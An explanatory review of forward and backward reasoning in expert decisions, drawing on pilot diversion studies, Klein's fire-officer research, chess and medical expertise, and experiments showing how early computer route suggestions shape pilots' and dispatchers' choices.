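# Forward and backward reasoning under time pressure, and how automated advice changes which one people use

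## What are forward and backward reasoning, and how can an observer tell which one a person is using?

A person making a decision can reason forward, working from the facts of the situation to an option of her own, or backward, starting from an answer that someone or something else has presented and checking it against the facts. The difference matters to designers of decision aids, which are automated systems that supply information or advice for a decision a human makes, because such a system can give a pilot or a doctor an answer before she has thought of one.

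*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical emergency devised for a flight-simulator study with professional pilots. An airliner flying from Tenerife to Munich is over open sea, about halfway to the European mainland, when a passenger vomits, turns pale and complains of extreme chest pain. A doctor in the next seat suspects a heart attack. The captain must choose an airport for a diversion, a landing somewhere other than the planned destination. Casablanca is nearest, Faro in Portugal is about ten minutes further, and she could also turn back to Tenerife.

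Suppose the captain has monitored the airports around her since take-off. She knows which are in reach and what the weather is like at each, weighs the ten minutes against the easier onward journey from Faro, and chooses Casablanca. Now suppose she opens a tablet, finds Casablanca at the top of its list, and looks for reasons against it. The runway is long enough, the wind is within limits, and there is fuel to spare, so she diverts there. She chooses the same airport in both cases and may even have consulted the same facts, but in the second she need not consider Faro unless she finds something wrong with Casablanca.

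Captains check a candidate answer in both forward and backward reasoning. The modes differ only in whether the captain produced that candidate herself or was given it, for example on a screen. A captain who sees a recommendation, sets it aside and works out her own options is still reasoning forward. The presented answer can also come from a person. One pilot told Zhang and colleagues that a captain should keep his favourite airport to himself at first, because a first officer who hears it will tend to agree.

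A captain can name an airport without help because of situation awareness, which is knowing what is going on, what it means and how it is likely to develop. Airlines also teach an order in which to use that knowledge. In autumn 1992 Lufthansa set up a working group with experts from the German Aerospace Center, and the group settled on the mnemonic FOR-DEC, for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Each step has a question attached, such as "What's the matter?" for the facts. The hyphen marks a pause in which the crew asks whether anything essential is missing before anyone decides.

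*Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams* (Soll, Proske and colleagues, 2016) tells this history and opens with a flight that shows what the options step is for. In July 2000, a Hapag-Lloyd crew flying from Crete to Hanover could not retract the landing gear, and the aircraft burned far more fuel than planned. The crew chose Vienna as their alternate and kept heading there as the fuel ran down, instead of landing at an airport on the way. The engines stopped, and the aircraft came down 600 metres short of the runway, with only a few minor injuries. FOR-DEC has since spread to hospitals and German nuclear power plants, although Soll and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether it, or any of its rivals, improves decisions in everyday flying.

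### A decision made twice

Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021) argue in *Forward Reasoning Decision Support* that a recommendation, meaning a complete answer such as "divert to Casablanca", does not spare the captain most of those steps. In high-stakes work a human usually answers for the outcome, so a human has to decide whether to follow the machine. No system is always right, and many questions have no single right answer, so the captain cannot know in advance whether she would want this particular output. Zhang and colleagues call this output uncertainty. To resolve it, she must work back from the output to the facts and reconstruct the decision. The machine and the person therefore both make the decision, with little gain from having both.

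Attaching an explanation does not change this much. It may help the captain notice an error, but she still comes in at the end, as a supervisor, and people are bad at supervising a system that usually works. Zhang and colleagues instead propose starting from the human decision maker. The machine would help her as she moves from the facts to an answer, for instance by sifting large amounts of data.

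This is a conceptual argument without an experiment of its own, and its strength depends on how much work the reconstruction takes. If checking an answer takes as much work as deciding, the machine saves no effort. But some answers, such as the solution to a crossword clue, are far easier to check than to find. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) extends the distinction to language models that give users finished solutions to edit, and it allows for recommendations that are easy to verify. It also notes that an early suggestion can help a person get started but can also anchor her thinking, keeping it close to that suggestion.

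An operator, the person responsible for the decision, can also avoid deciding twice by accepting a recommendation without reviewing it, though this is less desirable. The pilots whom Zhang and Reicherts cite said they would not trust an AI system blindly, but they also rejected the idea of reviewing every recommendation it made. An operator who skips the review risks overreliance, which means following a decision aid when her own knowledge, if she had used it, would have led to a better choice. Much overreliance comes from automation bias, the habit of letting an automated cue replace one's own looking and checking. Backward reasoning is distinct from both. For example, a captain who reads the recommendation "Casablanca" and tests it hard has reasoned backward, but has relied on the machine no more than she should.

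### Other uses of the same words

In programming, forward and backward chaining are two ways of running a set of if-then rules. For example, a program might have two rules: if a passenger has chest pain and is pale and sweating, the landing is urgent; if the landing is urgent and Casablanca is the nearest airport, divert to Casablanca. A forward-chaining program starts with the known facts. It applies the rule about symptoms, adds "the landing is urgent" to those facts, then applies the rule about airports and arrives at Casablanca. A backward-chaining program starts with the goal, "divert to Casablanca". It finds the rule that ends there, takes that rule's two conditions as new goals, and repeats the process until it reaches known facts. Given the same rules and facts, both programs reach the same conclusion, so a programmer can choose between them for efficiency. With people, the direction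 can change the answer, because a recommendation, unlike a program's goal, implies that the conclusion is true.

Medical researchers use a similar pair of terms. Vimla Patel and her collaborators found that expert doctors tended to reason from findings to a diagnosis, which they called forward or data-driven reasoning, while novices tended to reason from a suspected diagnosis back to the findings, which is backward or hypothesis-driven reasoning. *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) applied these terms to the design of AI tools, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own pair is similar. But the two pairs classify some cases differently. A physician who suspects a blood clot in the lung at first glance, and then orders the test for it, is hypothesis-driven in the medical sense. In research on how a machine's answer affects people,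 she counts as reasoning forward because she formed the hypothesis herself.

An experiment by Norman, Brooks and colleagues shows that the labels "forward" and "backward" can easily mislead. Psychology undergraduates diagnosed electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. One group listed the features of the tracing before diagnosing, while the other worked out a diagnosis and then identified the features that supported it. The second, "backward" group was right 61.3 per cent of the time, against 41.9 per cent for the "forward" group. Part of the gap may have arisen because the researchers took the tracing away from the forward group once they had listed its features. When the forward group could keep the tracing, the backward group was right 61.9 per cent of the time and the forward group 49.4 per cent, still a significant difference. Students in both groups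 had to find the diagnosis themselves, so the result is not evidence in favour of machine recommendations.

Multiple-choice exams are closer to the captain's situation with her tablet, since the answers are on the page. In *Visualizing cognitive processes in medical education*, Klutmann, Dietzsch and colleagues (2026) asked 210 German medical students to explain how they had reached their answers. They counted a student as reasoning forward if she worked from the question itself, and backward if she relied on the choices. This is the sense that matters for decision aids. They also label backward reasoning "data-driven" and forward reasoning "hypothesis-driven", the reverse of the usual pairing, so it is safer to go by what the participants had in front of them than by a study's label for their reasoning.

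The distinction between forward and backward reasoning is separate from the one between fast and slow thinking. Dual-process theories divide thought into a quick, intuitive kind, System 1, and a slow, analytical kind, System 2. Wang and colleagues discuss backward reasoning as one of the places where System 1 interferes with System 2, but forward reasoning can also be fast. A captain who recognises Casablanca as the answer within a second is reasoning forward quickly, while one who spends five minutes looking for flaws in the tablet's suggestion is reasoning backward slowly. Klutmann and colleagues coded the instant recall of a known fact as a quick form of forward reasoning, and it made up 3.5 per cent of their forward answers. It is also unclear whether slow thinking prevents errors. Norman (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, reviews the evidence and disputes the idea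 that errors arise in fast thinking and that slow thinking corrects them. He argues that both kinds of thinking produce errors, and that the cause is missing knowledge.

### Inferring the mode

Researchers can't observe reasoning directly, so they have to use what people say, which options they consider and in what order, what information they open, and how long they take to infer whether they are reasoning forward or backward.

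Speech is the closest an observer can get to direct evidence. In a think-aloud study, participants voice their thoughts as they work. If a captain reasons aloud towards Casablanca before she has touched the tablet, there is little doubt about which kind of reasoning she is using. But *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of doctors' diagnoses, points out that people can voice only the thoughts they attend to. Their reports may therefore leave out whatever happened automatically, and expertise is largely automatic. Norman, Young and Brooks conclude that clinicians probably cannot observe in themselves the rapid retrieval by which they recognise a case. An expert who reasons forward quickly may therefore have very little to report.

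Silence is also hard to interpret. According to *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students' Think-Aloud Protocols*, a long pause can mean that the participant is overloaded, or that the activity has become so automatic that they have nothing to say. Some people also talk less than others, so a quieter participant isn't necessarily thinking less. In *What Is Going Through Your Mind?*, German participants made an average of 103 statements in twelve minutes of a simulation, Americans 82, and Indians 49.

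An experimenter might ask people for their reasons to fill the gaps. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which voicing one's thoughts left performance unchanged, while instructions to explain them improved it. So a researcher who keeps asking "why that airport?" may cause some of the reasoning she meant only to record. Explanations given afterwards may instead justify a decision already made. An airline instructor told Soll and colleagues that pilots use FOR-DEC "rather as a justification of a decision". A crew that has already made up its mind can go through facts, options and risks aloud, in the right order, and the transcript would look like exemplary forward reasoning.

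Behaviour is harder to embellish than a person's own account of their reasoning. Zhang and colleagues noted whether each pilot considered only the airports at the top of the list or came up with options independently of its order, for example by looking for familiar airports or asking what the company preferred. But a pilot reasoning independently may look at the top of the list anyway. If someone on board has a heart attack, she wants the nearest airport, and if that is Casablanca and the system also recommends Casablanca, an observer can't tell from her first glance how she is reasoning. The behaviour becomes informative when the recommended answer differs from the one the person would have thought of, which a researcher can arrange in a simulator but can seldom count on elsewhere.

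The order in which people open information has the same strengths and faults as evidence. Wang and colleagues watched 14 hospital doctors use a diagnostic aid for intensive care. One deliberately began with the patient's vital signs so that he could form his own list of possible diagnoses before seeing the system's. Another found the system accurate on his first patient. For his second, he opened the predicted diagnoses before the findings behind them, and made a mistake. Few cases were this clear. Most of the doctors moved back and forth between forming a hypothesis, looking at the system's prediction and returning to the raw data, so a single label would describe their whole session poorly. Eye-tracking records the same kind of evidence in finer detail. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* treats eye movements as indirect evidence that needs other information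 to distinguish, say, comparing from summarising.

Decision time is the easiest sign to measure and probably the weakest. A captain who answers in ten seconds may have had a plan ready and seen the tablet confirm it, or she may have accepted its top line without reading it. One who takes three minutes may have been thinking independently or laboriously reviewing the tablet's advice. In the simulator study, timing ran from the moment the pilot called up the system, or switched it to emergency mode, until she announced an airport, so it left out any thinking she had already done while preparing during the cruise.

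Even together, these signs may not distinguish forward reasoning from a thorough check of a recommendation. Someone who checks thoroughly will collect the facts, compare alternatives and consider what the system has left out, just as she would without it. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with a scenario in which the destination airport was closed and there was no hurry to land. Two groups of pilots saw recommendations, and one group had already used the system throughout the normal flight. The researchers could not tell from the think-aloud records whether the recommendations had influenced the two groups' reasoning differently.

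## How do experts decide quickly when no machine advises them?

Experienced people who must decide quickly usually act on the first workable option they think of, without comparing it with others. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues reached this conclusion in the 1980s by interviewing American fire officers, and they built it into their recognition-primed decision model. Klein (1993) recalls in *Naturalistic Decision Making* that his team had expected officers to save time by comparing perhaps two options, but the officers insisted that they hardly ever compared options.

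### From recognition to action

In the model, a decision begins when someone recognises what kind of situation they are in. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander saw no smoke at the front, walked round the side and saw through a basement window that a laundry chute was burning. He took it for a vertical-shaft fire that had only just started. This gave him a plausible goal (putting the fire out before it spread), cues to watch (how far up the chute it had climbed), an expectation (his crews would get above it in time) and a plan (sending them to the first and second floors with hoses).

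So the action comes to mind together with the reading of the situation. If there is time, the decision maker then imagines carrying it out, which Klein calls mental simulation. If the action works, she goes ahead. If she sees a problem, she adjusts the action, and if she can't fix it, she drops the action and considers the next most typical one. Staff fighting a forest fire, for example, planned to move crews along one road until one of them noticed that a slight shift in the wind would bring the fire across it. They closed the road and used a less convenient one, without listing the strengths and weaknesses of the two. When there is no time for mental simulation, the decision maker carries out the first action that comes to mind.

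She is looking for an option that works, which may not be the best one available. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. It makes sense on a fireground, because an officer who kept searching for the best plan could lose control of the fire.

The commander's expectations also helped him discover that he was wrong. His crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor, and when he returned to the front of the building he saw smoke pouring from under the roof. He now judged that the fire was taking over the whole building. He called for a second unit and told his crews to stop fighting the fire and search for people. They got everyone out, although the fire gutted the building.

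Using mental simulation to check a candidate answer is still forward reasoning, because the person checking the answer also came up with it. For example, an electronic warfare officer on an American cruiser considered how to respond if Iranian fighters fired at his ship. The obvious answer was chaff, a cloud of material that distracts an incoming missile. But his ship lay between the fighters and the unarmed flagship it was escorting, and he realised the chaff might send a missile towards the flagship. He could reject the idea because he already had the positions of all the ships in mind. Someone who starts from a recommendation needs the same picture of the situation to find the flaw, but may not have formed it yet.

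### What the fire officers reported

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and asked about every moment when the officer could have taken at least two courses of action. They found 156 of these decision points in all.

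At 127 of these points, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and knew from experience what to do. At 18 he deliberated between options, and at 11 he had to construct a new one. The officers made 78 per cent of the decisions in under a minute. The researchers asked specifically whether the officers had thought of a particular earlier fire, and found only three cases. In one, an officer saw a billboard near a burning roof, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise the officers' many house fires seemed to have merged into a general idea of how a house fire goes.

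The researchers also had a category for choosing among options that someone else had supplied, as participants in laboratory studies often do, but they put none of the 156 decisions in it. So by their coding, the officers reasoned forward every time, even when they deliberated.

The counts depend on some generous definitions. Officers often could not name any alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked about options that a novice might foolishly consider, and sometimes suggested the options themselves. Many of the 127 may therefore have been moments that nobody on the scene would have called a decision. The officers also described their thoughts from memory, and the researchers did not formally check whether different coders would classify the answers the same way. To avoid hearing only what they hoped to hear, the researchers first asked for signs of deliberation and turned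 to other explanations only when they found none. But an officer could have compared options without noticing or remembering it. Klein accepts that he can't rule this out and argues that the burden of proof lies with those who believe it happened.

Later studies by Klein's group used a stricter test. Coders counted a decision as analytical if the decision maker compared two options at any point, even briefly. The coders agreed 87 to 94 per cent of the time.

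| Decision makers | Decision points | Share made by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders (the 1988 interviews) | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders (second study) | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders (second study) | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The 80 per cent that made the model famous is the highest figure, partly because the first study included trivial decisions. The second study of fire commanders looked only at difficult decisions, and there the experts relied on recognition a little more than half the time. The gap between experts and novices is in the direction the model predicts, but with so few decisions it could easily be due to chance. The engineers relied on recognition for 60 per cent of their decisions even though they were under no time pressure, so time pressure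 is evidently not the only reason people work this way.

### Are the first options any good?

Interviews can show that officers acted on their first idea, but they can't easily show whether it was good. In chess, a stronger player or a computer can rate every move. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, asked players to think aloud about positions from the middle of a game. The first moves players mentioned were much better than legal moves picked at random. This supports the model, although most legal moves in chess are poor, so random choice is easy to beat.

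In *Take the First* (2003), Johnson and Raab made the stronger claim that a familiar situation brings options to mind roughly in order of quality. They showed handball players videos of an attack, froze the picture, and asked each player for the first action that came to mind, then for any others, and finally for the best. Earlier options tended to be better than later ones. Johnson and Raab argued that an experienced player therefore does well to stop early and take the first option, since continuing mostly adds worse options that she may end up choosing.

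Chess evidence suggests that this depends on the player's skill. Medvegy and colleagues (2022) tested 34 players, including grandmasters, who came up with about three moves per position. Move quality fell from the first to the second and again from the second to the third. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the test with 92 mostly weaker players from the German Chess Association's mailing list. For each of four positions, players had 15 seconds to enter a first move, 45 seconds to add others, and four minutes to work through them and choose the best.

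These players entered 2.2 moves on average and chose their first in only 37.3 per cent of cases. Raab and colleagues interpret this as reliance on the heuristic, but it also means that the players usually abandoned their first idea once they had time to think. Experts rated the first moves slightly higher than the later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Players kept their first move more often in strategic positions (47 per cent) than in tactical ones (28 per cent), where a single concrete threat can decide the game. The researchers had predicted that stronger players would list fewer moves, but those players listed more, perhaps because they found moves faster in the 45 seconds everyone had. Coming up with a good first option seems to require considerable skill, which a confident club player may lack.

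### How much does a shorter clock cost?

Cutting experts' thinking time should do little harm to their play if they mainly recognise good moves, but a lot if they mainly calculate ahead. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) tested this by comparing normal games with speed chess, using masters and class B players, who are competent but much weaker. Two grandmasters rated the moves. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, reports that the loss of quality seemed small. He also reports the criticism that, in normal games, the ratings did not distinguish the masters from the class B players. Since the ratings did not reflect such a large difference in skill, they could also have failed to show a loss of quality caused by time pressure.

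Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, used results instead of ratings. They studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, played four to eight opponents at once and so had little time for each move. He played only slightly below his tournament strength.

The clearest numbers come from Chabris and Hearst (2003), who compared the same elite grandmasters in slow games, at about three minutes a move, and rapid games, at less than 30 seconds. A computer counted blunders, usually defined as moves at least one and a half pawns worse than the best available. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per thousand moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid ones. Chabris and Hearst considered this increase substantial and took it as evidence that calculation matters. Gobet pointed out that the players had five-sixths less time but made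 fewer than two extra blunders per thousand moves, a much smaller increase than he would expect if they depended on calculation.

Neither side had predicted how large the increase should be, so the figures can't settle their dispute. Gobet also notes that this kind of computer check catches only gross errors, whereas top players often lose by accumulating small ones. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess, and Calculation Accuracy Increases With Expertise* (2016) argues that even speed chess leaves time for some looking ahead, so a fast move need not rely on recognition alone.

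Whether grandmasters recognise a good move or calculate it matters little for the distinction between forward and backward reasoning, because either way they find the move themselves, and they can do so in seconds. The studies therefore give no reason to think that a short deadline alone forces experts to start from someone else's answer, though none of them showed players a machine's suggestion.

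### Does data-driven reasoning make experts accurate?

Other researchers studied the order in which experts use the facts. Larkin, McDermott and colleagues (1980), in *Expert and Novice Performance in Solving Physics Problems*, compared experienced physicists with beginners. Suppose a problem asks for the speed of a block at the bottom of a ramp. A beginner tends to start with the unknown speed, find an equation that contains it, notice that the equation also contains an unknown acceleration, and look for another equation to find that. An expert works out the acceleration from the slope and then the speed. Larkin and colleagues gave an explanation much like Klein's later one, that experts recognise patterns in a problem and these lead them to the relevant knowledge in a fraction of a second.

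Vimla Patel and Guy Groen found something similar in medicine. In *Knowledge Based Solution Strategies in Medical Reasoning* (1986), they gave seven cardiologists a written case of acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, and asked them to explain what was happening in the patient's body. The cardiologists who made the right diagnosis reasoned purely from the findings to the disease. The others also reasoned from a suspected disease back to the findings. In *Data-Driven Hypothesis Generation in Clinical Research* (2024), Jing, Cimino, Patel and colleagues report that Patel's group found the same link between data-driven reasoning and accuracy among psychiatrists and surgeons. They add that experts usually skip steps when they explain themselves, which makes it harder to tell whether an explanation matches the doctor's actual reasoning.

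Knowledge could explain both why some doctors reason forward from the data and why they are more accurate. A cardiologist who knows endocarditis well can go straight from the findings to the diagnosis, while one who doesn't has to guess and check, and is also more likely to be wrong. The link between forward reasoning and accuracy therefore doesn't show that doctors should always reason from the data.

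Experts' behavior on difficult cases fits this explanation. In *Medical Expertise as a Function of Task Difficulty*, Patel, Groen and Arocha (1990) found that experts stopped reasoning purely from the data when a case contained findings they could not fit together. They then formed hypotheses and tested them, as novices do on easier cases. This is sensible, because a doctor who doesn't know the answer would have nothing to try without hypotheses.

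Teaching experiments test more directly whether data-driven reasoning causes accuracy. If it does, students should improve when a teacher makes them use it. In the electrocardiogram experiment by Norman, Brooks and colleagues, the students who had to start from the data did worse. A beginner looking at a tracing doesn't know which bumps matter, and a possible diagnosis gives her something to look for. The result shows that copying the order in which experts reason won't give a beginner the knowledge that makes the order work. The participants were psychology undergraduates, so the experiment can't show that a cardiologist would benefit from the same instruction.

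### Students with the answers on the page

Participants in the studies so far had to come up with their own answers, but the medical students in the study by Klutmann and colleagues chose from answers supplied by an exam rather than a machine. They took a compulsory family medicine test, in two groups half a year apart. The test ended with two case studies, each with several multiple-choice questions, and after each question the students typed how they had reached their answer. Six coders first judged whether each explanation contained any clinical reasoning, then classified the sound reasoning as forward or backward. For a question about appendicitis, one student wrote that surgeons should operate as soon as possible and that the patient should therefore fast on admission, which the coders counted as forward. Another wrote only that none of the other choices would have been appropriate,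 which they counted as backward.

Forward reasoning was more common in both groups. Its share ranged from 66.7 per cent on one diagnostic question to 98.9 per cent on a factual one, so seeing possible answers did not by itself stop students from working out their own. A captain with a tablet may not do the same, because a recommendation singles out one option, unlike the list of choices in an exam. These students also knew the subject well, with average exam scores of 80 and 84 per cent, and they may have wanted their explanations to look respectable.

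Students who scored at or above the median had 3.3 times the odds of using forward reasoning that weaker students had, and 2.7 times the odds of using backward reasoning. The difference between the two estimates could be chance, so the results don't show that forward reasoning is more strongly linked to performance. Weaker students more often gave no clinical reason at all. One had been unable to identify either of two lung conditions and "simply took a mixture".

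In the second group, the odds that students reasoned backward were also about 2.5 times as high on a follow-up question as on the first question of a case. Klutmann and colleagues suggest that the earlier question may have fixed one diagnosis in the students' minds. The first group showed no such difference, and the two exams used different questions, so it's hard to know which result to trust.

### When recognition fails

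An expert's first option depends on her reading the situation correctly. One of the fire officers led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the source of the fire at the back, and sprayed it, but the water had less effect than it should have. He backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement.

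The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, noise and effect of water didn't go together as they had in the fires he knew. His experience had misled him about where the fire was, but it also let him recognize that something was wrong. A newer officer might have made the same mistake without knowing that a fire so hot should have been louder, and a startled one might have noticed nothing.

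Experts sometimes face a situation they don't recognise. One fire in the interviews, at an oil pumping station, took almost a week to contain, and the local crews had never dealt with anything like it. Officers deliberated at 8 of its 22 decision points, compared with 10 of 134 in all the other incidents, and eventually brought in consultants. They also decided in groups and had hours for some of the decisions, so the fire's novelty was probably not the only reason they deliberated more often.

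A familiar option can also hide a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, and it can affect strong chess players as well as beginners. A player who spots a well-known way to force checkmate in five moves may overlook an unfamiliar way to do it in three. Satisficing makes this more likely, because a player who has found a move that works has no reason to keep looking. In most emergencies this does little harm. But Klein and colleagues warn against relying on recognition to predict what an enemy will do, because a commander then needs to find the worst possibility and may settle for the most typical one.

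Mental simulation has its own limits, because people can test an interpretation only against stories they can imagine. In 1988 two Iranian F-4 fighters circled closer to an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, and one locked on with its targeting radar. Klein describes how the captain tried to imagine that they were about to attack, but couldn't see why an attacker would fly in plain view with his radar on. He concluded that the pilots were harassing him and held his fire, and they eventually flew away.

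An Israeli general had reasoned in much the same way in 1973, when a Libyan airliner strayed over Sinai. It seemed about to land and then turned west, and he could not imagine why an innocent pilot would do that, so he decided that the flight was hostile and had to be stopped. The crew had in fact lost their way, and 108 people died when Israeli fighters brought the plane down. The cruiser's captain could have been just as wrong about the F-4s, but he had prepared for that possibility. He had told his crew what signs would mean a missile launch and had decided how close the fighters could come before he fired.

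## What changes when people see the computer's suggestion before they have thought of their own?

Pilots who see a computer's route before planning their own tend to adopt it. This saves time and fuel if the route is good, but if it is poor, they may accept a plan they would not choose on reflection. Much of the evidence comes from an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), reported in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They gave each of 30 airline pilots one of three versions of a tool for changing an aircraft's route in flight.

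### Three versions of one tool

Crews often change routes because storms move and winds differ from the forecast. The diversions that Zhang and colleagues studied are much rarer. The tool showed a map of the United States with either the current weather or a forecast for an hour later. It could hold up to four routes at once and calculate the arrival time and remaining fuel for each.

Ten pilots used each version. The sketching group drew their own routes by clicking on navigational fixes, the named points that airways connect, and the computer filled in details such as fuel and recommended altitudes. The request group could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The automatic group could do both, and at the start of each case the tool also showed them the shortest route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. These pilots were told they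 could accept it, keep the original route or develop their own.

The sketching group had to reason forward because they had no answer to check. The automatic group had an answer from the start, and the request group could decide how much to work out before asking for one.

The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying and thought aloud as they planned. They all worked through the same four cases in the same order. Layton and colleagues mention no deadline, so the experiment tests the effect of an early suggestion without added time pressure.

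### Two good suggestions

On the first flight, from Portland to Northbrook, a line of thunderstorms too tall to fly over lay across the route. All 30 pilots went round it to the north. The computer's route passed close to the storms. Nine of the ten pilots in the request group chose it, as did nine of the ten in the automatic group, but only two in the sketching group did. Six other sketching pilots stayed further north.

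Layton and colleagues considered all these routes reasonable. But the sketching pilots, unlike most of the others, had thought about whether the forecast might be wrong. One wondered what would happen if the storms moved north and new ones started to "pop up".

The researchers traced this to the moment when a pilot sketching a route reached a fix where he had to choose between staying north of the storms and starting to turn south towards his destination. He zoomed in on the map to decide, and saw how close the southern leg came to the forecast storms. In the other two groups, 18 of the 20 pilots looked at the computer's whole route on the national map and concluded that it was fine. Many of them never displayed the airways.

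The pilots who could get a route from the computer also tried fewer alternatives. Four sketching pilots drew routes both north and south of the storms, and none of the other 20 did. But this measure counts only routes that appeared on the screen. One pilot in the automatic group talked about the tailwinds on a southern route but never drew one.

The researchers had predicted that people who received a suggestion would think less about uncertainty in the forecast, but they had not noticed that the prediction applied to the Portland flight. They admitted that, as designers, they had "unintentionally mimicked" the pilots in the automatic group.

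On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, the computer helped pilots choose the better route. They could again pass a line of storms on either side. The southern route looked easier because the storm there was smaller, but it had headwinds, while the northern route had tailwinds. Going south took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Four pilots in the sketching group went south, compared with one in the request group and none in the automatic group.

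Three of the sketching pilots had never opened the wind map, which helps explain the mistake. Only three of the ten pilots in the request group opened it, but nine still went north because the computer's route did. The recommendation made up for the check most of them had skipped, but it would not have protected them if the computer had been wrong about the winds.

### One poor suggestion

The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was harder. Storms covered a large area, and the tallest rose 10,000 feet above the aircraft's maximum altitude. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer thunderstorms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two might have merged. But the computer treated the forecast as certain, so it counted a gap between storms on the map as safe. If a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and rain, the computer proposed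 a better route to the west.

Layton and colleagues picked this case to find out whether pilots would use what they knew about storms to reject the suggestion. One pilot in the sketching group chose the eastern route, compared with three in the request group and four in the automatic group.

The automatic group looked more widely than anyone else, which counts against the obvious explanation that they stopped looking once they had an answer. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the request group, a statistically significant difference.

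| Flight | What the pilots did | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Tried more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Tried more than one direction | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| | Went north, like the computer's route | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Tried more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
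| | Chose the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Tried more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| | Went north, like the computer's route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

*Each group had ten pilots.*

The problem arose when the pilots compared the routes. Several in the automatic group produced a western route but rejected it solely because they found moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They saw no other plausible route, so they went back to the eastern one.

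The eastern route was almost bound to win this comparison, because the computer had selected it for having no forecast turbulence. Its weakness was that the storms on either side might grow, which a turbulence forecast wouldn't show. The pilots had looked for an alternative, but they judged it by a standard that the computer's route already met. They also seem to have treated that route as their default.

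One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. This was overreliance, since his own judgement would have served him better. Layton and colleagues still object to "overreliance" as an explanation, because the pilots had not accepted the suggestion blindly and a designer cannot learn from the word where the pilots' reasoning went wrong.

Pilots who reasoned forward without any help could also search poorly and end up going east. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route had planned one leg at a time, each time picking the next fix that seemed further from the storms. He therefore never compared going east with going west, and he too said afterwards that the west was clearly better. Another sketching pilot flew east around the entire storm system and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required.

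### How much weight can four pilots bear?

The difference between one pilot in ten and four in ten is weak evidence. If the versions of the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about three times in ten. A longer NASA report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues' *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, says that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but the difference is three people. Layton and colleagues also write that a design could "induce 40% of the pilots" to choose badly, although one sketching pilot in ten made the same choice without any suggestion.

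Another problem is that every pilot had the flights in the same order. The automatic group saw two good suggestions before the poor one, and may have learned to trust the tool. A pilot who met the San Antonio flight first might have been more suspicious. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing an answer early from the effect of recent experience with good answers.

The computer's suggestion had little effect on the fourth flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans. There was a single storm near Dallas, drifting northeast. The computer recommended going north of it, which saved three minutes and about 2 per cent of the fuel but took the plane downwind of the storm, and pilots normally pass upwind. Seven pilots in the automatic group went north, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Layton and colleagues suggest that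 the computer's advice mattered less here because there were fewer possible routes, so pilots could more easily think of the alternatives themselves.

One pilot in the request group reasoned backward well. He asked for a route, and the computer recommended a northern one, so he sketched a southern route to compare. He then saw that he might be able to fly over the storm, so he relaxed his limits and asked again, but the computer still recommended the northern route. After thinking about how the storm might move, he chose the southern route.

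The evidence that suggestions change pilots' choices is much stronger than the evidence that they make those choices worse. The groups differed most clearly on the Portland flight, where the choice of route didn't matter much.

### Would it help to think first?

A NASA report with almost the same title as the pilot study, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) combined the two groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. A tool is brittle if it works well in the situations its designers anticipated and fails in others. The usual safeguard against this is to have a person make the final decision.

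Smith and colleagues found that an early suggestion can undermine this protection. It affected both how people assessed the situation and how they judged the alternatives, and a poor suggestion could strongly influence them toward a poor decision. People assess the situation before they compare alternatives, so a dispatcher who has accepted the computer's assessment of the weather may compare routes carefully and still miss the danger. Finding the effect in dispatchers also makes it less likely that it is limited to pilots, who in airline work often receive a plan that someone else has prepared.

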